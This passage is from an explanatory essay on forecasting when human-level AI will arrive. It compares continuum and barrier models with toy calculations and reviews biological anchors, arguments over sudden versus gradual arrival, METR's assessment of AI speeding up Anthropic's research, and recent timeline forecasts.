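A fivefold increase a year is about 0.7 powers of ten. If computation has to grow in proportion to neurons, it must grow by 5.7 powers of ten, which takes 5.7 / 0.7, or about 8 years. But larger networks usually need more training data. If the data has to grow as fast as the network, computation grows with the square of the number of neurons. That doubles the required growth to 11.4 powers of ten and the time to about 16 years.

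The answer depends just as much on how fast computation grows. If it only doubled each year, because money or electricity ran short, the same two increases would take 19 and 38 years. So someone who believes in a continuum with no barriers can still expect human-level AI to arrive late in the century.

### Waiting for discoveries

For the barrier model, suppose researchers have the same chance of getting past a barrier every year, however long they have already tried. If the average wait is m years, the chance that the barrier remains after t years is e^(−t/m).

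If there is one barrier and the average wait to pass it is 15 years, the chance of passing it within five years is 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%.

Now suppose there are three barriers with an average wait of five years each, and researchers can't start on one until they have passed the previous one. The average total is again 15 years. If there were always another barrier to pass, the number passed in five years would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. The chance of passing none would be e^(−1), or 36.8%. The chance of passing exactly one would also be 36.8%, and of exactly two, 18.4%. These add up to 92%, so the chance of passing all three barriers within five years is 8%.

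If researchers can work on all three barriers at once, each has a 63.2% chance of falling within five years, and the chance that all three fall in that time is 0.632³, or about 25%.

| Barriers | Chance of passing all within 5 years | Median wait | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, mean 15 years | 28% | 10 years | 15 years | 14% |
| Three in sequence, mean 5 years each | 8% | 13 years | 15 years | 6% |
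| Three in parallel, mean 5 years each | 25% | 8 years | 9 years | Under 1% |

A single barrier makes both very early and very late arrival more likely than three in sequence do. The single barrier has a 6% chance of being overcome in the first year, compared with about 0.1% for all three in sequence. So a forecaster needs to know both how many barriers there are and whether people can work on them at the same time. Different groups are now working on world models, robot control and learning after deployment, so the work looks more parallel than sequential, although nobody can start on a barrier until someone notices it.

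### What a success or a stall should change

On the continuum model, a benchmark that AI passes on schedule shouldn't change the forecast date. One that it passes early suggests that progress is faster than the forecaster thought, or that the distance is shorter. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made this kind of adjustment to their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, more data suggested the figure was 75%.

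The implications of a stall in AI progress depend on its cause. If a chip shortage stops computation from growing for two years, the continuum model's predicted date for human-level AI moves about two years later. If computation keeps growing but performance doesn't, that is evidence against the model itself.

On the barrier model, if the average wait for a breakthrough is known, time without one doesn't change the expected further wait. If the average is 15 years, the expected further wait is still 15 years after five years without a breakthrough. In practice, nobody knows the average. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 5 years or 30, and ten years pass without a breakthrough. The chance of this was 14% if the average is 5 years and 72% if it is 30. The forecaster should now put only 16% on the shorter average, and the expected further wait rises from 17.5 years to 26.

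On this model, a success changes the forecast a great deal if it means a barrier has been passed. Passing the first of three sequential barriers cuts the expected wait from 15 years to 10 and raises the chance of finishing within five years from 8% to 26%. A benchmark passed through growth alone doesn't change the forecast, unless someone had said beforehand that it lay beyond the barrier. A continuing trend is weak evidence either way, because it would look the same right up to the barrier.

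Forecasters' timelines have swung more than the trends they follow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that full automation of AI research within three years had become about half as likely. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes short timelines becoming more popular after the first reasoning models, then scepticism in 2025 and a rapid return to short timelines in early 2026. It says that AI kept getting a bit more useful every month throughout.

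### Sudden or gradual arrival

Only the model with one barrier predicts sudden change after a long period of little progress. Suppose a new design takes ten years to find and computation grows fivefold a year. Developers will then have nearly ten million times as much computation as when the search began. Performance could jump suddenly if the new design can use all of it at once. But if the design starts out clumsy, as the first general-purpose computers did, performance will rise slowly even after the barrier is overcome.

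AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump in technology by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, it would have taken to get as far. Computer chess, for instance, jumped by a bit over five years' worth in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years' worth seem to be rare on measures that people care about, and AI Impacts had verified only around five such jumps.

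The group then considers reasons AI might be an exception. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would be most of the work. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps. Another possible reason is that a company with one human-level system can run a great many copies of it. But any software can be copied, and a new music player doesn't transform the world, because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying seems unable to cause a jump by itself, though it can enlarge one that has another cause.

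Byrnes thinks the exception is real. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that the undiscovered design he expects will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* puts the research needed to cross that gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes argues that language models became useful early by imitating human text, while a system that has to work everything out for itself is useless until it has nearly all the machinery it needs. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned games by playing itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. He also challenges anyone who expects a smooth rise to name a bottleneck that would let the new design do impressive things yet hold it below superintelligence through hundreds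 of person-years of work.

In a long comment under the essay, one reader replies that the first version of the new design will probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime, and that improving it will take time. Developers could also combine it with language models or train it partly by imitation, so it would be useful sooner and the rise in capability would be more gradual. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. A gradual rise seems likelier if the design needs a lot of computation at first, since companies would put early versions to work. Byrnes expects that a single gaming computer could train it, and if he is right, much of the reply fails. His estimate rests on his reading of the brain, so it's hard for others to check.

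### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to date advanced AI by comparing machines with brains is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which she wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy. She forecast transformative AI, which she defined by its effect on the world instead of its level of intelligence. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody would be able to afford it. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* sets out her anchors:

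| Anchor | What it measures | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Everything one brain computes over a lifetime | 10^27 |
| Neural network | Training a network that computes as fast as a human brain | 10^32 to 10^37 |
| Genome | The same, with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 |
| Evolution | Everything that animals' neurons have computed since neurons evolved | 10^41 |

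For the neural-network anchor, Cotra took the relation between size and training computation in existing networks, which were comparable in size to animal brains, and extended it to a network as big as a human brain. GPT-3, one of the largest networks of 2020, does about 3.5 × 10^11 operations for each word or part of a word. By Moravec's conversion, a mouse's brain does 10^11 operations a second and a person's does 10^14.

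The evolution anchor is also based on animals. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one performed 10^4 operations a second, like a tiny worm, for a total of 10^25 operations a second. Neurons have existed for roughly 600 million years, or 10^16 seconds, which brings the total to 10^41 operations.

She expected the computation needed to halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She also expected spending on the largest project to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Her weighted average of the anchors gave a 50% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by about 2052. The evolution anchor alone put that date at about 2090.

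Progress has since been faster than she assumed, at least in algorithms. If the compute needed to train a model to a given performance halves every eight months, as was found for language models, it falls by a factor of about 180 in five years, compared with about four under her assumption. In 2022 she moved her own median estimate earlier, to about 2040.

*Examining Evolution* argues that the evolution anchor is far too low. Natural selection works on whole animals in their surroundings, so a simulation of evolution might have to follow every atom. The essay estimates that this would take 10^70 operations, although the figures it gives multiply to only about 10^60. Either number would make the simulation infeasible, but engineers don't need to rerun evolution atom by atom. The more serious problem is that evolution may have needed great luck to produce intelligence. If so, repeating everything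 that animals' neurons computed would probably not produce it again.

A broader objection to all the anchors is that they measure how much computation is available and leave out ideas that nobody has had yet. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* gives the example of Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical statements. Cyc grew to 30 million statements after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The number was doubling every six years, so it would reach 100 million in 2032, the size at which its makers hoped Cyc would know as much as a typical person. Despite this steady trend toward a set target, hardly anyone believes that Cyc will be intelligent in 2032.

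Critics also compare AI with synthetic life. In 2010 biologists made a living cell that ran on a genome they had assembled from chemicals. They had copied nearly all of its design from an existing bacterium, so their success was little help in predicting how soon anyone could design a bacterium from scratch. Similarly, a language model trained on human writing may be poor evidence of how well its makers understand intelligence.

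Cotra's method did allow for ideas in a limited way. Her trend in algorithms averages over many past inventions, and the evolution anchor roughly estimates how much compute a blind search would take if ideas ran out. But an average of inventions that reduce the compute needed for training can't predict when someone will invent what makes a missing ability possible. The anchors are therefore most useful to someone who already accepts the continuum view.

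### AI that speeds up AI research

Both toy models assume that people do the research at a constant pace, and that assumption has started to fail. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

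The main measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The article adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

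This estimate should be treated with caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Different choices of analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

On the continuum model, such an acceleration shortens the wait and makes the distance matter less. Suppose better methods count as extra computation, and the overall pace starts at its present level and doubles every two years. The 8-year climb then takes 3.9 years and the 16-year climb takes 5.5, so the gap between them shrinks from eight years to less than two. This works only if the pace can keep doubling, which would be hard if experiments need more chips than anyone can make.

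On the barrier model, the forecast depends on whether AI helps to find new designs. If AI halves the average wait for every barrier, the chance of success within five years rises from 28% to 49% for one barrier, from 8% to 32% for three in sequence, and from 25% to 65% for three in parallel. But if half the work of finding a new design is coding and the other half is having the right idea, making the coding ten times faster only cuts the search to 55% of its original length, and no improvement in coding can cut it below 50%.

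ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said of METR's findings that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If those contributions are needed to pass a barrier, the measured speed-up may have barely shortened the wait for human-level AI. McCandlish also said METR thinks the pace could increase further by default.

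Byrnes expects AI research done by AI to change little. He thinks language models will help people find the new design only in the way that software libraries and search engines do. He also thinks most of the jump will already have happened by the time the new design can do excellent research, so self-improvement would only shorten an already short period. AI Impacts said it would take a runaway feedback loop more seriously if quantitative models showed an unusually fast and persistent one. METR's report is the first detailed evidence of that kind, but a year of acceleration at one company can't show that the loop will persist.

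Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) responds to the same report. She now works at METR but didn't work on the report. She points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, she had used biological anchors to estimate a 50% chance of transformative AI within about three decades.

### Current forecasts

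Forecasters define their targets so differently that their dates are hard to compare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second target also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but adoption alone seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. The paper adds that rewording the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

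The AI Futures Project has moved furthest. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In August the project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that the milestone would need a speed-up of 20. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, his lower bound, it would take nearly four years.

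METR's report then made these forecasts out of date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from it that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November, and they say they don't yet know why their model was wrong. They now expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace the best human researchers. Most of their simpler extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but these largely draw on the same company's recent data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

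These are continuum forecasts in their method, since they extend trends to an endpoint, but the group allows for obstacles. In August, Lifland moved his forecast later because training data might run short, and Brendan Halstead suggested that progress could slow if AI's judgement and trustworthiness lagged behind its technical skill. All their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

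The table shows their forecast alongside three others. Karpathy's comes from his October 2025 interview with Patel, and the panel's comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 | Trends in AI progress, including AI's own contribution |
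| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same |
| Byrnes, 2025 | AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field | Probably 5 to 25 years, so about 2030 to 2050 | One undiscovered design |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AI that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person, leaving out physical work | About a decade | A judgement about several missing abilities, such as continual learning |
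| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 | Many separate judgements, with no shared view on barriers |

Byrnes offers his range with little confidence, and he left it unchanged when he added a note to the essay in July 2026. He argues that five years is possible because language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that 25 is possible because valuable ideas sometimes stay hidden for a long time. His example of a hidden idea was the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude have now proved it. If the proof stands, it is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that language models will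 remain ordinary research tools. It wouldn't refute him, because his test for human-level AI is more like founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year without help.

Karpathy's estimate of a decade fits either view. He expects people to solve the missing abilities one by one, which could mean several barriers or a long stretch of ordinary engineering. LeCun's remark that human-level AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" gives a rough number of barriers but not how long each would take to overcome. If there were three, each taking five years on average, the toy model would give an 8% chance of human-level AI within five years if researchers had to tackle them in sequence, and 25% if they could work on all three at once.

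The panel answered before METR's report and GPT-6 Astra came out. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The date is still uncertain, because the institute's definition covers every occupation, and a single missing ability could delay the last few for years.

Others who follow the same evidence as the AI Futures Project stop short of its conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives a somewhat under 50% chance that AI will replace human AI researchers in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it had happened by the end of 2028. He also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. This is consistent with Christiano's long-standing argument that AI will advance without a sudden jump, since gradual progress can still be fast.
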